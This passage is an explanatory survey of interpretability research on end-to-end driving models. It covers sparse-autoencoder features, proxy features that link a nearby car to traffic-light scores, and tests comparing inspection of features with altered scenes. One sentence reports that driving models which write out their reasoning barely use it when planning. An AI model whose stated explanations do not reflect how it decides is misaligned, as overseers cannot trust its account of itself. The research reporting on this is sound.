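Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a layer whose units each respond to several things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a list of numbers, only a few of which may be active at a time. This restriction encourages each number to stand for one recognisable thing. For each number, researchers then collect the images that activate it most, label it, and change its value to see how the driving model's output changes.

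In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this to GTRS, a driving model that scores possible paths separately for collisions, compliance with traffic lights and other criteria. One group of features was active when another car was close ahead. When they replaced such features with their average values, the collision scores changed, as expected, but so did the traffic-light score. They suggest that close cars in the training data often appear at junctions or red lights, which would make the car a proxy feature, much like the grass.

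The intervention shows that the feature affects the traffic-light score. The feature's label is less certain, because a researcher inferred it from example images, and a feature that responds to cars ahead might also respond to the junctions where they stop. Adding a stopped car to an image of an empty road would help separate the two. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features linked to errors improved the model's driving scores without retraining. Suppressing the car feature would be risky, however, because the model also uses it to avoid collisions. It would be safer to cut only the feature's connection to the traffic-light score.

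They also warn that heatmaps of influential pixels can mislead. A feature may depend on lighting or on the layout of the whole scene, which no patch of pixels represents. In GTRS, the network's structure can also make the centre of the image look important regardless of the feature.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026) directly compares image edits with changes to internal features. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built a planner that receives a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route, then chooses among 50 possible paths. They first measured what the features depended on by combining 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The route and motion history accounted for the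 remaining two-thirds. These shares depend on how much the chosen inputs differed, but they show that the features were not simply copies of the route and motion.

The researchers then used software to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. In a separate test, they raised each of these features directly and measured the effect on braking. If a feature that rises at a red light helps to stop the car, raising it should increase braking. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.17, so one explained only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's response to a red light was therefore a poor guide to its effect on braking. The researchers tested the planner only on recorded driving, so its choices did not affect later camera images.

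Part of the difficulty may lie in the sparse autoencoder itself. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders tend to split a continuous quantity, such as position, into many separate features. The size of ALVINN's grass patch was also a continuous quantity. The paper instead groups several numbers into each feature, and uses these features to trace a behaviour back to the training data. Hiding fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens, the small units into which the model's data is divided, removed a robot's habit of recovering from failures. That habit was useful, but the same procedure might also locate the data behind a shortcut.

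### Inspection or altered scenes

The best argument for looking inside a model is that testers can alter only what they think of altering. If 20 things in a scene can each be present or absent, there are about a million combinations to try. Pomerleau's weight diagram drew attention directly to the upper corners of the image. Few people testing a traffic-light score would have started by altering the car in front, but Motzkus and Bernhard could see the connection in the model.

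Inspection can also show whether visual information is missing inside a model or present without affecting its actions. According to *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), earlier tests found that some driving models hardly react to badly corrupted images but react strongly to a false speed reading. Such tests don't show which fault is responsible. If the information is missing, engineers would need to improve how the model processes images. If it is present but unused, as with the instructions that π0.5 mostly ignored, they would need training examples in which the action depends on it.

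The argument for altered scenes is that they test driving directly. Researchers can replace the grass with a barrier and see whether the vehicle stays in its lane, without having to label any features correctly. Xing and colleagues detected a shortcut, reduced it and confirmed the improvement without examining any activations. Altered inputs can also test a model's explanation of itself. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examines driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing information about the car's motion and route lowered the planning scores sharply, while removing the written reasoning hardly changed them.

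An inspection that finds no problems is also weak evidence that a controller is safe. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations they tried, depending on the model, probably because other features carried the same information. An engineer who switched off a "grass" feature and saw no change in the steering couldn't conclude that the controller ignored grass.

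Testing a controller in altered scenes works better than inspecting its network when someone can name the change in advance, such as a missing verge or a moved object, as long as the controller acts in those scenes and doesn't merely predict a recorded driver's choices. Inspection is more useful for deciding which scenes to build, but there is still little evidence that it does this reliably in large networks. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could plant several shortcuts in a controller's training data and give two teams the same number of hours to find them, with only one team allowed to inspect the network.
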